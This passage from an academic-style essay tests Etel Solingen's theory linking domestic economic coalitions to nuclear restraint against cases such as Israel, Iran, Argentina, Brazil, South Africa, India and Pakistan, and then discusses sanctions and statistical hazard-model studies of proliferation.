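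Solingen explains why Israel keeps its arsenal secret. An open declaration would have split governing coalitions that included opponents of nuclear weapons. Senior officers worried that reliance on the bomb would leave them with fewer tanks and aircraft, and American aid paid for about half of the defense budget. Banks and companies that depended on foreign capital feared sanctions. Even the nationalist Likud party had a reason for silence, because announcing a nuclear deterrent would have weakened its argument that Israel needed the West Bank as a defensive buffer.

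This is a convincing account of the secrecy, but it does not explain why liberalizing governments kept the weapons. A simple answer is that they faced no foreign penalties for doing so. In 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding with President Nixon that Washington would stop pressing for inspections as long as Israel did not test or announce a bomb, and Israel's exporters lost nothing. The case therefore supports the part of the theory that depends on foreign penalties, but contradicts the stronger claim that liberalizing leaders see little use for a nuclear option.

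Differences between Israel's parties also did not reliably predict its nuclear policy. Solingen expected the Labor Party's victory in 1992 to make Israel more willing, eventually, to join a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Foreign Minister Shimon Peres said in 1993 that Israel would sign up the day after a comprehensive peace. That peace never came, so the promise was never tested. Likud, which Solingen associated with protected firms and blue-collar workers, later led much of the economic liberalization. Benjamin Netanyahu cut welfare and sold state companies as finance minister between 2003 and 2005. Even in the 1980s, the two parties' voters held similar views on nuclear weapons. In a survey Solingen cites, 46 percent of Likud supporters and 43 percent of Labor supporters thought that using them could be justified.

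One way to defend the theory is to treat Israel as a special case. The historian Avner Cohen describes it as unique, shaped by a determination to have nuclear weapons and great caution about revealing them. He may be right, but a theory based on nine countries is not convincing if many of them are special cases.

### Iran under the shah

Iran has changed economic direction more often than the other four countries, so it offers the most chances to check whether nuclear policy changed too. Hoeller (2025), in *The Interactions Between Global Actions and the Iranian Nuclear Program*, divides the program's history into five phases and identifies a turning point in each where outside pressure interacted with domestic decisions. For Solingen's theory to hold, those decisions must have changed with the ruling coalition.

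Solingen names Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi as a leading example of a liberalizing ruler. The shah ratified the NPT in 1970, welcomed Western companies and in 1974 co-sponsored the proposal for a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. But that year he also founded an atomic energy organization and announced plans for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, far more than any developing country had. That June he reportedly told a journalist that Iran would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought, a remark his government denied. Akbar Etemad, the organization's first head, later recalled that the shah wanted Iran to be able to build a bomb if its neighbors did. Iranian negotiators spent years resisting American demands for a veto over reprocessing.

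The shah is also a doubtful liberalizer. He relied on oil income, state banks, tariffs and one of the largest armed forces in the region. In 1975 he sent student inspectors into the bazaars to punish merchants for high prices, and his courts fined or jailed thousands of them. His economy had more in common with Iraq's than with South Korea's, although he had warmer relations with the West. If he counts as liberalizing mainly because of his friendly foreign policy and his support for a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the theory is circular, because supporting the zone is part of the nuclear restraint it is meant to explain. The zone would also have suited a ruler who expected to dominate the Gulf with conventional forces. He had not built a bomb when the revolution overthrew him in 1979, but we cannot know whether he would have built one given another ten years and a reprocessing plant.

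### The revolution and Rafsanjani

The Islamic Republic nationalized banks, insurance companies and heavy industry in its first year, and its constitution put foreign trade under state control. The new government also stopped campaigning for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It began by shutting down most of the existing nuclear program, although Solingen's theory implies that it should have been keen on one. Work stopped on the German-built power reactors at Bushehr, and many nuclear scientists left the country. The new leaders saw the reactors as an expensive form of dependence on the West.

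Iran revived its nuclear work around 1984, in the middle of its 1980–1988 war with Iraq, and bought centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987. During the war, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and bombed the unfinished reactors at Bushehr. Iran did turn inward before the weapons effort, as Solingen would expect, but the delay of several years and the circumstances of the revival suggest that the war did more to cause the effort.

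The revolution also changed Iran's enemies, since the shah had been on good terms with the United States and Israel and the Islamic Republic was hostile to both. A realist can attribute everything after 1979 to the new threats. Solingen would answer that the new coalition created these threats by choosing confrontation. Comparing the shah with his successors cannot settle this, because the coalition and the threats changed together. Changes in the ruling coalition within the Islamic Republic are a better test, because its main rivals stayed the same for long periods.

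President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, elected in 1989, tried to rebuild Iran with foreign loans, private business and trade with Europe and Asia. Merchants and moneylenders in Tehran's bazaar supported him. In 1994, Solingen saw an unresolved struggle between these groups and radical Islamists, which she thought might explain why Iran's nuclear policy was so unclear. Rafsanjani denied seeking a bomb, but one of his vice presidents said in 1992 that Muslims must "cooperate to produce an atomic bomb", regardless of UN efforts to prevent it.

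Later events count against the theory, because Iran came closest to a dedicated bomb project under its two most outward-looking presidents up to that time. Rafsanjani's government kept buying nuclear technology, including more centrifuge parts from Khan's network in the mid-1990s. His successor, Mohammad Khatami, was even more interested in foreign investment and better relations with the West. Yet the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, which puts the program's most organized weapons work under Khatami.

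Solingen's defenders can correctly reply that an Iranian president does not hold the most power. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei became supreme leader in 1989, with authority over the armed forces and nuclear policy. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, answered to him and ran much of the secret nuclear work. The president's limited power probably explains why reformist presidents could not end the program. But if Khamenei and the Guards were the real ruling coalition, that coalition barely changed for more than thirty years, so it cannot explain why nuclear policy changed several times in that period.

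One of these changes came in 2003, the year after an opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz. In October, with American troops in Iraq, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, hoping for trade and technology. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran also halted its weapons design work that autumn because of international pressure. Iran's worst regional enemy, Saddam Hussein, had just fallen, but American power on its borders had grown, so realism predicts either less interest in a bomb or more, depending on which threat one stresses.

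### From Ahmadinejad to the 2015 agreement

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in August 2005 after a campaign that promised to put oil money on ordinary families' tables. He made the nuclear program a symbol of national pride, and in 2007 the central bank issued a banknote with an atom printed over a map of Iran. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges and in 2010 began enriching uranium to almost 20 percent, a level at which most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material is already done. Solingen's theory predicts this behavior from a nationalist coalition. The timing does not fit the theory exactly, because Khatami's outgoing government had already announced that Iran would resume converting uranium, the step before enrichment.

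The UN Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled the payments. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, its currency collapsed, and the economy shrank. Hassan Rouhani, a cleric who had negotiated the 2003 suspension, told voters that it was good for centrifuges to turn, but people's lives had to turn as well. Iranians elected him president in June 2013.

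Rouhani's government reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China within months, and a full agreement in July 2015. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and let inspectors see far more than before. In return, the other governments lifted most nuclear sanctions in January 2016. Foreign oil companies, aircraft makers and carmakers came back to negotiate.

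The 2015 agreement is the best evidence from Iran for the coalition argument. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States were as hostile in 2014 as in 2011, but Rouhani, who needed foreign investment, had replaced Ahmadinejad, who had mocked sanctions, and Iran accepted limits it had rejected for years. Two facts weaken this evidence. American and Iranian officials had begun secret talks in Oman in 2012, with Khamenei's approval, while Ahmadinejad was still president. The oil embargo was also hurting everyone the state paid, so an inward-looking government might have made a deal too, though perhaps a narrower one. Iran kept its enrichment plants under the agreement, so Rouhani limited the nuclear option in exchange for trade but did not abandon it.

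### The American withdrawal, the strikes and after

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The French oil company Total, which had signed a large gas contract the year before, pulled out within months because it could not risk losing access to American banks. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them one at a time. By April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz, it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

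Rouhani was still president, and the government that had signed the agreement was now moving toward weapons-grade uranium faster than Ahmadinejad's had, so a change of coalition cannot explain the escalation. It had begun in 2019, before conservatives won parliament in 2020 and passed a law, over the government's objections, that required more enrichment. Iran's leaders seem to have been responding mainly to the loss of what they had been promised.

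The next presidents do not fit a simple pattern either. Ebrahim Raisi, a conservative elected in 2021, continued enriching uranium to 60 percent. Masoud Pezeshkian, elected in July 2024, promised to get sanctions lifted, as Rouhani had. During his first year, Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium rose from about 165 kilograms to about 440, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Kwong (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Tehran was seeking leverage to win relief from sanctions that had blocked investment and stalled growth. If so, Iran enriched more because it wanted access to the world economy and had little else to bargain with. Solingen's argument does not account for a government that builds up its nuclear program to trade.

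Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could then no longer verify the location of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. At the end of September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted.

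In late December shopkeepers in Tehran's bazaar closed their shops to protest the currency's collapse. The protests spread across the country until security forces crushed them in January 2026, killing many people. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba, who had close ties to the Guards, succeeded him in March. These events increased the threat to Iran and strengthened the people least interested in foreign trade, so a later decision to build a bomb would fit either theory. A decision to give up enrichment would be more informative. Realists could attribute it to military defeat, but it would be hard to explain with Solingen's theory unless the new leadership had also changed its economic strategy.

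### How sanctions can strengthen the opponents of openness

In the IGCC interview, Solingen described a dilemma for governments that impose sanctions. Closed autocracies account for most recent violations of nonproliferation commitments, so they attract most of the sanctions, but they are the best able to withstand them. They depend less on trade and can shift the hardship onto people who have no say.

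Sanctions can also change who holds power inside the country. Arthur Stein, a contributor to Solingen's edited book, argues in *Sanctions, Inducements, and Market Power* that a government resisting sanctions has to intervene in its own markets, which strengthens the state. Autocracies can adopt such measures most easily. Someone has to decide which importers get foreign currency when it is scarce, and trade moves to people who can smuggle when banks refuse to handle payments.

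In Iran, the Revolutionary Guards were well placed to benefit from sanctions. Their construction company took over gas projects that foreign firms had abandoned or avoided, and a consortium linked to the Guards bought control of the national telephone company in 2009, officially as part of a privatization. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported that the fourth round of UN sanctions, passed in June 2010, was directed partly at the Guards. But measures against banks and shipping also hurt the private merchants who had supported Rafsanjani and Rouhani. A merchant who cannot get a letter of credit from a foreign bank goes out of business, while a Guards company with its own docks and a claim on the state budget can survive and buy his assets.

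However, the 2012 sanctions on Iran helped Rouhani win an election and gave Khamenei a reason to let him negotiate. Sanctions can therefore make a government more willing to bargain in the short run, even as they gradually weaken the groups that favor openness. They do less of this damage if they end quickly after a deal than if they last for decades.

Scholars also disagree about how often sanctions work. Uppsala University (2025) puts the success rate at 20 to 30 percent and finds that, of the states under major nuclear sanctions, only Libya and South Africa gave up their programs voluntarily. In 2012, Solingen counted two and perhaps three of the four main cases since the 1990s as successes. Much of the difference comes from Iraq. Uppsala credits military force with ending its program, while Solingen notes that Saddam's government had become receptive before the 2003 war. Both are partly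 right, since war and inspectors destroyed the program in 1991 and sanctions then helped to keep Saddam from rebuilding it.

Solingen does not conclude that governments should do nothing, and she notes that none of her contributors recommended it. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) argues that sanctions served American policy well when diplomats combined them with incentives, and attributes several reversals to the first Trump administration's reliance on punishment alone. But incentives depend on trust. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) sets out three conditions for deterring a nuclear program with sanctions: the threat must be credible, the penalty must outweigh the value of the program, and the government must believe it can avoid the penalty by holding back. CNAS argues that American conduct toward Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea has badly damaged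 this last belief.

In the earlier worked example, let q be the chance that a government loses market access even if it gives up its nuclear program. Restraint then reduces the risk of losing access only from p to q, so the left side of the inequality becomes (p − q) × L × w. The government with 70 percent outward-looking support forwent the bomb when p was 0.5 and q was 0. If q rises to 0.4, the expected loss it can avoid falls from 3.5 to 0.7, below the nationalist gain of 1.8, and it pursues the bomb. Rouhani's government was in roughly this position after May 2018, having lost its customers even though it had kept the agreement.

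## Cases from other regions: Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, India and Pakistan

*Nuclear Logics* covers only East Asia and the Middle East, so cases from other regions can show whether its argument holds more widely. Solingen had already used Argentina, Brazil, India and Pakistan when she developed the argument in a 1994 article, and had mentioned South Africa in passing, so these cases are not an entirely independent test. But India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after the article appeared, so she could not have fitted the theory to those decisions.

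### Argentina and Brazil

The Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programs both began under nationalist governments. Juan Perón, who ruled Argentina from 1946 to 1955 with the support of trade unions, state firms and protected manufacturers, announced in the early 1950s that his country had mastered nuclear fusion. He had believed an Austrian physicist's false claim. In Brazil, the government of Getúlio Vargas restricted foreign investment and tried to buy three uranium centrifuges from West Germany. After Vargas died in August 1954, his successor, Café Filho, wanted foreign capital. According to Solingen, he dismissed the admiral behind the purchase and gave the United States a two-year monopoly on uranium research and mining in Brazil. Juscelino Kubitschek, who won the next election with the backing of the old Vargas coalition, returned to an independent program in 1956. Brazil's nuclear policy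 changed each time the coalition did, although these changes came more than a decade before the NPT, when a nuclear program carried little economic risk.

Later military governments in both countries borrowed heavily abroad and courted foreign companies, but still protected much of local industry. They rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Argentina's economy minister from 1976 to 1981, José Martínez de Hoz, was a committed liberalizer who wanted to shrink the state, yet Argentina began a secret enrichment program in 1978. Solingen argues that the navy, which ran the nuclear program, was strong enough to defend it.

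American pressure also had an effect her theory does not predict. Monteiro and Debs write that Argentina in 1978 and Brazil in 1979 started secret enrichment programs after Congress restricted the supply of enriched uranium to countries outside the NPT. Market linkage should give people at home a reason to oppose a nuclear program, but in these cases it led nuclear officials to ask for their own enrichment plants.

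The same restrictions brought Argentina and Brazil together. In 1977 Vice President Walter Mondale visited West Germany to try to stop it from supplying Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Argentina and Brazil responded by jointly calling for nuclear collaboration, and in 1980 their military presidents, Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, agreed to cooperate on nuclear fuel. Solingen treats this agreement as the start of the rapprochement and as evidence that dictatorships can cooperate. The agreement built trust between the two governments, but it was not an act of nuclear restraint, because they were cooperating partly to get around export controls and neither gave anything up.

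In 1984, Figueiredo refused the Brazilian air force's request to approve a "peaceful" nuclear explosion for March 1985, just before he was to hand power to a civilian. He feared the foreign reaction and saw no benefit for Brazil's security. Brazil had been in a debt crisis since 1982, so he also had reason to worry about how its creditors would react.

Raúl Alfonsín became president of Argentina in December 1983, and José Sarney became president of Brazil in March 1985. Late in 1985 the two civilian presidents set up a joint committee on nuclear policy, and from 1987 they toured each other's previously restricted nuclear facilities. Neither was a convinced economic liberalizer. Both tried to control inflation with price freezes, and in February 1987 Sarney stopped paying interest on Brazil's debts to foreign banks. Five months later he visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

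These visits are difficult for the coalition argument to explain because the closest nuclear cooperation up to then came while Brazil was openly defying its creditors. Democracy explains them better, since both presidents had taken over from military rulers and wanted control of the officers' secret projects, and a friendly neighbor made those projects harder to justify. Solingen answers that economic liberalization and nuclear cooperation both advanced moderately in these years, without a breakthrough. That describes Alfonsín's economic policy fairly but overstates how much Sarney liberalized.

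The breakthrough came after Carlos Menem took office in Argentina in July 1989 and Fernando Collor in Brazil in March 1990. Both presidents promised to open their economies and sell state companies. In November 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear weapons, and in December 1991 they accepted international inspection of all their nuclear activities. Collor closed a suspected test site. Menem put his planning director, who wanted to privatize the nuclear industry, in charge of a program that the navy had controlled for more than thirty-five years. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

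Most of the economic opening came after the renunciation. Brazil's average tariff fell from about 32 percent in 1990 to about 14 percent by 1994. In both countries exports and imports together equaled only about 15 percent of national income in 1990, so exporters were hardly powerful enough to have forced the decision. The sequence fits the later version of Solingen's theory, which emphasizes leaders over interest groups. Menem's case also shows the risk of classifying governments by party, since he led the party that Perón had founded.

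The best evidence that economic interests mattered comes from Brazil in 1993. Collor had resigned over a corruption scandal, and his successor, Itamar Franco, was courting nationalists and the military. The lower house of Congress still approved the inspection agreements, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. Comparable evidence is missing for South Korea and Taiwan.

Monteiro and Debs date the last direct conflict between Argentina and Brazil to 1828 and find no evidence that either program responded to a security threat. They argue that both countries wanted technological independence and energy, and changed course when better relations with each other and with Washington seemed more useful. This is close to Solingen's account. The lack of a threat cannot explain why the two governments refused full inspections for two decades and then accepted them.

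These cases are limited evidence, however. Jacques Hymans, whom Monteiro and Debs quote, concluded that Argentina's program "was not aimed at building nuclear weapons". If he is right, Menem gave up ambiguity and some freedom from inspectors, which is much less than a threatened government would give up. Brazil also kept its enrichment technology, under inspection.

### South Africa

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons and is the only state to have destroyed an arsenal it made itself. Its white minority government feared encirclement by hostile Black and communist-led states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After Portugal withdrew from Angola in 1975, Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped a Marxist movement take power there.

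F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ended the program within months. The enrichment plant that supplied the weapons closed on 1 February 1990, and dismantling lasted from July 1990 to September 1991, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk first told the public in March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

By then the regional threat had faded. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed agreements for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for South Africa to give up Namibia. Soviet influence was shrinking. De Klerk was also preparing to share power. The day after the enrichment plant closed, he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main Black liberation movement. Officials destroyed about 12,000 documents on the program. According to South African History Online, people later explained this as an effort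 to keep a future government from rebuilding the weapons.

South Africa was also in economic trouble. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans, the currency fell sharply and the government froze repayments on much of its foreign debt. Business leaders were worried enough to fly to Zambia that September to meet the exiled ANC. In 1986 the US Congress banned new investment in South Africa and many imports from it.

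But their complaint was about apartheid. Many people suspected that the government had nuclear weapons, but it kept them secret, so mining executives and bankers could not campaign openly against them. Sanctions were also harshest several years before the weapons program ended, while President P. W. Botha's government was still building bombs. Giving them up would have brought him little economic relief, because foreign governments would have kept most of their sanctions in place over apartheid. In the earlier formula, q was almost as high as p.

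De Klerk's political reforms changed that, because once apartheid was ending, joining the NPT could help South Africa return to normal trade and diplomacy. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the treaty, but all five of Congress's main conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid. Economic pressure therefore helps explain the political reforms that made disarmament worthwhile, but it is harder to show that the pressure led directly to the decision to disarm.

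Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with South African nuclear policymakers to examine the roles of security, international pressure and politics within the organizations involved. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* lists him among the scholars who are not persuaded that a reduced threat explains the decision to disarm, while others think that the end of the Cold War made it possible. According to the article, military and intelligence bodies, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company privately resisted disarmament, while the foreign ministry argued that it would make South Africa a respected member of the international community.

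This division partly matches Solingen's expectations, since a state arms company and a nuclear agency belong to her inward-looking coalition. But the foreign ministry was concerned with reputation, which fits a theory based on norms at least as well. Solingen counts South Africa among the countries where liberalizing coalitions prevailed, citing Foreign Minister Pik Botha's 1991 remark that his country wanted to join the IAEA "club". De Klerk's government sold the state steel company in 1989, but his party had governed since 1948 with high tariffs and large state firms, so the change in its economic strategy was recent and incomplete.

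De Klerk said in 1993 that the deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to foreign relations. Both reasons are plausible, but the timing fits the first better. The weapons program continued through the worst of the financial crisis and ended soon after the Cubans agreed to leave.

### India

India's 1974 test fits Solingen's theory. The government had nationalized the largest banks, kept out most foreign manufactures and regarded the NPT as a form of colonialism. The next government, led by Morarji Desai from 1977 to 1979, began to liberalize the economy, and Desai strongly opposed nuclear weapons. Rajiv Gandhi loosened some economic controls in the 1980s and agreed with Pakistan in 1988 that neither would attack the other's nuclear facilities. But by most historical accounts he also approved work on usable weapons around 1989.

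A much larger opening began in 1991, when India nearly ran out of foreign currency. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao and his finance minister, Manmohan Singh, cut tariffs, removed many industrial licenses and sought foreign investment. Rao neither accepted nor fully rejected a Pakistani proposal that year for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Solingen thought his minority government was too weak to promise more. In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert. India had come close to testing, but its government was economically exposed, the United States was a powerful trading partner, and Rao held back after President Clinton urged him not to go ahead.

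In 1994 Solingen described India's main opposition party, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), as a clear example of an inward-looking coalition. In its platform, the party opposed foreign loans, investment and imports and called for India to build and deploy nuclear weapons. It was gaining support from industries that competed with imports, such as food processing and car manufacturing. The BJP's Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister in March 1998, and India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May.

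The United States immediately applied the Glenn amendment, which Congress had strengthened in 1994. Under the amendment, it ended most aid, military sales and government credit, barred American banks from lending to the Indian government and opposed World Bank loans for anything beyond basic needs. Japan, India's largest aid donor, suspended new loans. In June Moody's lowered India's credit rating to below investment grade. Solingen's theory depends on this kind of punishment, which affected private lending as well as aid.

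But the sanctions did not last. In July 1998 Congress exempted credit for food exports, because American wheat farmers feared losing sales to Pakistan, which had also tested nuclear weapons. In August India raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. In November Clinton used a new waiver to restore bank lending and export credit to India. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries in September 2001, when he needed allies for the war in Afghanistan. Market linkage also exposes exporters in the country that imposes sanctions, and in this case American food exporters won relief within two months.

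The BJP government raised import duties in its first budget, in June 1998, but then adopted policies that its old platform had opposed. It opened insurance to foreign companies in 1999, removed most remaining import quotas by April 2001 and sold several state firms. Solingen's expectation about the bomb was correct, but the expected hostility to foreign trade and capital soon faded, which showed that a nationalist government could have nuclear weapons and open its economy at the same time.

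Singh, the former finance minister, became prime minister in 2004. In July 2005 he and Bush announced a plan for civilian nuclear trade between their countries. India agreed to put fourteen of its twenty-two power reactors under international inspection and kept the others for possible military use. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states had formed because of India's 1974 test, allowed its members to sell India nuclear fuel and equipment. The two governments signed their agreement that October.

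India's 2008 gain in nuclear trade is a harder problem for the theory than the 1998 tests. A defender of the theory could argue that the BJP was still an inward-looking party when it decided to test. But in 2008 one of India's leading liberalizers obtained nuclear trade without giving up any weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 warheads. Solingen's stronger claim implies that governments that open the economy should also try to close the weapons program. Governments of both main parties have opened India's economy further since 1998, and neither party has tried to close the program.

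India's size helped it escape lasting punishment, because American companies wanted its market and officials in Washington wanted a partner against China. India kept the weapons partly for security. Vajpayee told Clinton in 1998 that he was worried about China, which had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan, which China had helped to get them. Those threats were years old, so they do not explain why India tested when it did. The change of government does, since the tests came two months after the BJP took power, but Rao's preparations show that interest in testing was not limited to the BJP.

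### Pakistan

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who nationalized much of Pakistan's industry, started the country's nuclear weapons program in 1972, soon after India had helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. The case fits both Solingen's theory, because of his economic policy, and the security explanation, because of his military position.

Nawaz Sharif, who became prime minister of Pakistan in November 1990 with the support of business groups, seemed like he might change the country's nuclear policy. His government proposed a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1991. It also expressed interest in joining the NPT without India if Washington restored the aid it had cut off over the nuclear program. Japan delayed a $400 million loan in 1992 because of the program. In 1993 Moeen Qureshi, a former World Bank vice president who briefly led a caretaker government, strengthened the central bank and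 tried to freeze nuclear work.

Neither Sharif nor Qureshi controlled the nuclear program. Solingen notes that President Ghulam Ishaq Khan reportedly refused to let elected politicians negotiate over it, and that Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter and twice prime minister, said the military had kept her uninformed. Cuts in defense spending would have helped the two men attract foreign lenders but antagonized parts of the army. As with Iran's presidents, the liberalizers' failure doesn't count against the theory because they lacked control, but for the same reason their years in office provide little evidence of what a liberalizing coalition would do if it had control.

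Sharif was prime minister again when India tested in May 1998. Clinton offered him aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not respond with its own test. Pakistan had little foreign currency and depended on the IMF, so Sharif had good reason to expect severe economic damage. Pakistan tested anyway on 28 and 30 May, and on the first day his government froze foreign-currency bank accounts to stop money from leaving the country. Solingen's exception for governments with an inward-looking nuclear neighbor could cover this case, but then India's bomb would explain most of Pakistan's decision.

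### Which dates count

Scholars can reach different conclusions about whether the ruling coalition changed before nuclear policy did, depending on which nuclear decision they choose. In Argentina and Brazil, generals with mixed economic policies made the 1980 agreement, inspections of secret plants began under presidents who resisted orthodox reform, and liberalizers made the 1990 renunciation. In India, the 1974 decision supports the theory, but the 2008 decision counts against it. Counting only acts that are hard to reverse, such as tests, binding inspections and dismantling, would narrow the choice, but it would also exclude the Argentine and Brazilian visits of 1987, which are among the best evidence for democracy as a rival explanation.

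Another difficulty is that the Cold War ended, making closer ties with the United States more attractive, at about the same time as governments in all five countries turned toward freer markets. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their nuclear options, while India and Pakistan did not. The first three had no serious foreign enemy left, whereas India and Pakistan still faced each other, and India also faced China. Solingen could reply in 1994 that the liberalizers in India and Pakistan were politically weak, but that answer no longer works for India, where economic liberalization has survived for more than three decades.

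| State | Coalition at the decision | Nuclear outcome | Order of events | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Liberalizing under Menem in 1990 | Renounced weapons in 1990; joined the NPT in 1995 | Cooperation, then a liberalizing president, then renunciation | Good for the renunciation, poor for the earlier cooperation |
| Brazil | Liberalizing under Collor in 1990 | Renounced weapons in 1990; joined the NPT in 1998 | Same as Argentina, with most tariff cuts after the renunciation | Good for the renunciation, poor for the visits of 1987 |
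| South Africa | Long inward-looking, with a reforming leader from 1989 | Dismantled six weapons in 1990–91 | Sanctions, then a weaker regional threat, then a new leader and disarmament | Partial; security and the coming change of government fit the dates better |
| India | Inward-looking in 1974; nationalist BJP in 1998 | Tested in 1974 and 1998; still has weapons | Economic opening from 1991, then tests, then further opening | Good in 1974, mixed in 1998, poor since |
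| Pakistan | Inward-looking in 1972; liberalizing prime minister and powerful army in 1998 | Built weapons; tested in 1998 | Weapons program, then partial liberalization, then tests in reply to India | Good for the start, poor for the tests unless the exception for a nuclear-armed neighbor applies |

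## Statistical tests and the problem of measuring coalitions

Case studies leave scholars free to choose which countries and dates count, as the arguments over India and Argentina show. Statistical studies reduce that freedom. Researchers apply one rule for dating nuclear programs to every country in every year, then check whether programs start more often under some conditions than others. The comparison includes countries that never considered a bomb as well as those that built one. But dating a program still takes judgment, and researchers also need a numerical measure of ruling coalitions. Many have used trade openness, a substitute that Solingen rejects.

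### How a hazard model works

Several of these studies use a hazard model, a tool that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it estimates the risk that a country without a nuclear weapons program will start one in a given year. In its simplest form the model is

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(bx)

The risk in year t is h(t). The baseline risk, h0(t), applies to a country whose x is zero, and it can change over time. The condition under study is x, for example trade openness in percent, and the researcher estimates b from the data. If b is zero, exp(bx) equals 1 and openness does not affect the risk. If b is negative, more open countries have a lower risk.

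Suppose that b is −0.02 (an invented figure) and that a country with trade openness of 30 percent has a 1 percent risk of starting a program each year. If its openness rises to 80 percent, the extra 50 points multiply the risk by exp(−0.02 × 50), or about 0.37, so the yearly risk falls to 0.37 percent. Over thirty years, the chance that the country starts a program would be about 26 percent at the lower level of openness and between 10 and 11 percent at the higher one.

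Unless the researcher adds a term that lets the effect vary, the model multiplies the risk by the same factor in 1955 as in 1995. This fits Solingen's argument poorly, because in the earlier worked example an outward-looking government held back only if it had good reason to expect a penalty. Economic penalties for nuclear programs were rare before the 1970s, so an average over the whole nuclear age mixes years in which, under the theory, coalitions should matter with years in which they should not.

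### The first large studies

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset with three stages: exploring the nuclear option, actively pursuing weapons, and acquiring them. They used hazard models and multinomial logit, a method that estimates the probability of each of several outcomes. Proliferation was more likely in countries that were economically developed, faced external threats, lacked a great power's security guarantee, or were poorly integrated into the world economy. The last result fits Solingen's argument, but the results on threats and guarantees fit realism just as clearly, so the study does not make either explanation unnecessary.

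The separate stages are useful because Solingen's theory is about what governments want, while acquiring a bomb also takes engineers and often foreign help. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received help with the most sensitive technology. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for such help, and both refused. Kroenig concluded that the ability to get nuclear weapons explains better than the desire for them which countries have them. If so, a country's failure to acquire a bomb is weak evidence of restraint, and whether its government explored or pursued one is a better test of Solingen's theory.

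It also matters whether a researcher measures the level of trade openness or its recent change. A high level suggests that a country already has many exporters, who could form a lobby. A rapid rise may mean that a leader has recently staked his future on exports, which is closer to the argument of *Nuclear Logics*. The two measures can give different answers in a case like South Korea, where trade was growing fast when Park began his nuclear program. A researcher who expected rising openness to prevent programs would have to count the case as a failed prediction.

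Jo and Gartzke (2007) dated nuclear programs independently of Singh and Way. They separated a state's opportunity to build nuclear weapons from its willingness to do so, and concluded that scholars had greatly exaggerated the influence of domestic politics. Part of their evidence was their finding that democracy had a negligible effect on both the pursuit and acquisition of nuclear weapons. This finding does not contradict Solingen, who had already argued that democracy does not explain nuclear restraint. Singh and Way also found no clear effect of democracy, while Kroenig found that democracies were somewhat more likely to proliferate.

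The two datasets differ on which countries had nuclear weapons programs. Way and Weeks (2012) compared them in *Making it Personal* and found that Singh and Way recorded Egypt and Libya as pursuing nuclear weapons for some years, while Jo and Gartzke did not. Jo and Gartzke recorded full programs in Sweden and Yugoslavia, which Singh and Way placed below that threshold. These choices matter for Solingen's theory because Nasser's Egypt and Gaddafi's Libya are two of her inward-looking cases, whereas Sweden had a capitalist economy that depended heavily on exports. Jo and Gartzke's list therefore omits two countries that support her theory and includes one that does not. However, Sweden's main nuclear effort came before the NPT, outside the period she set out to explain.

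Egypt is the clearest example. Jo and Gartzke reasoned that its nuclear ambitions never became a program because it failed to acquire a large reactor for making plutonium. A later update of Singh and Way's data lists Egypt as pursuing weapons from 1965 to 1974, so the pursuit ended in the year Sadat announced his economic opening, as Solingen would expect. Both readings are defensible, but Egypt supports Solingen's theory only in Singh and Way's data. It is irrelevant to the theory in Jo and Gartzke's because they record no pursuit that could have ended.

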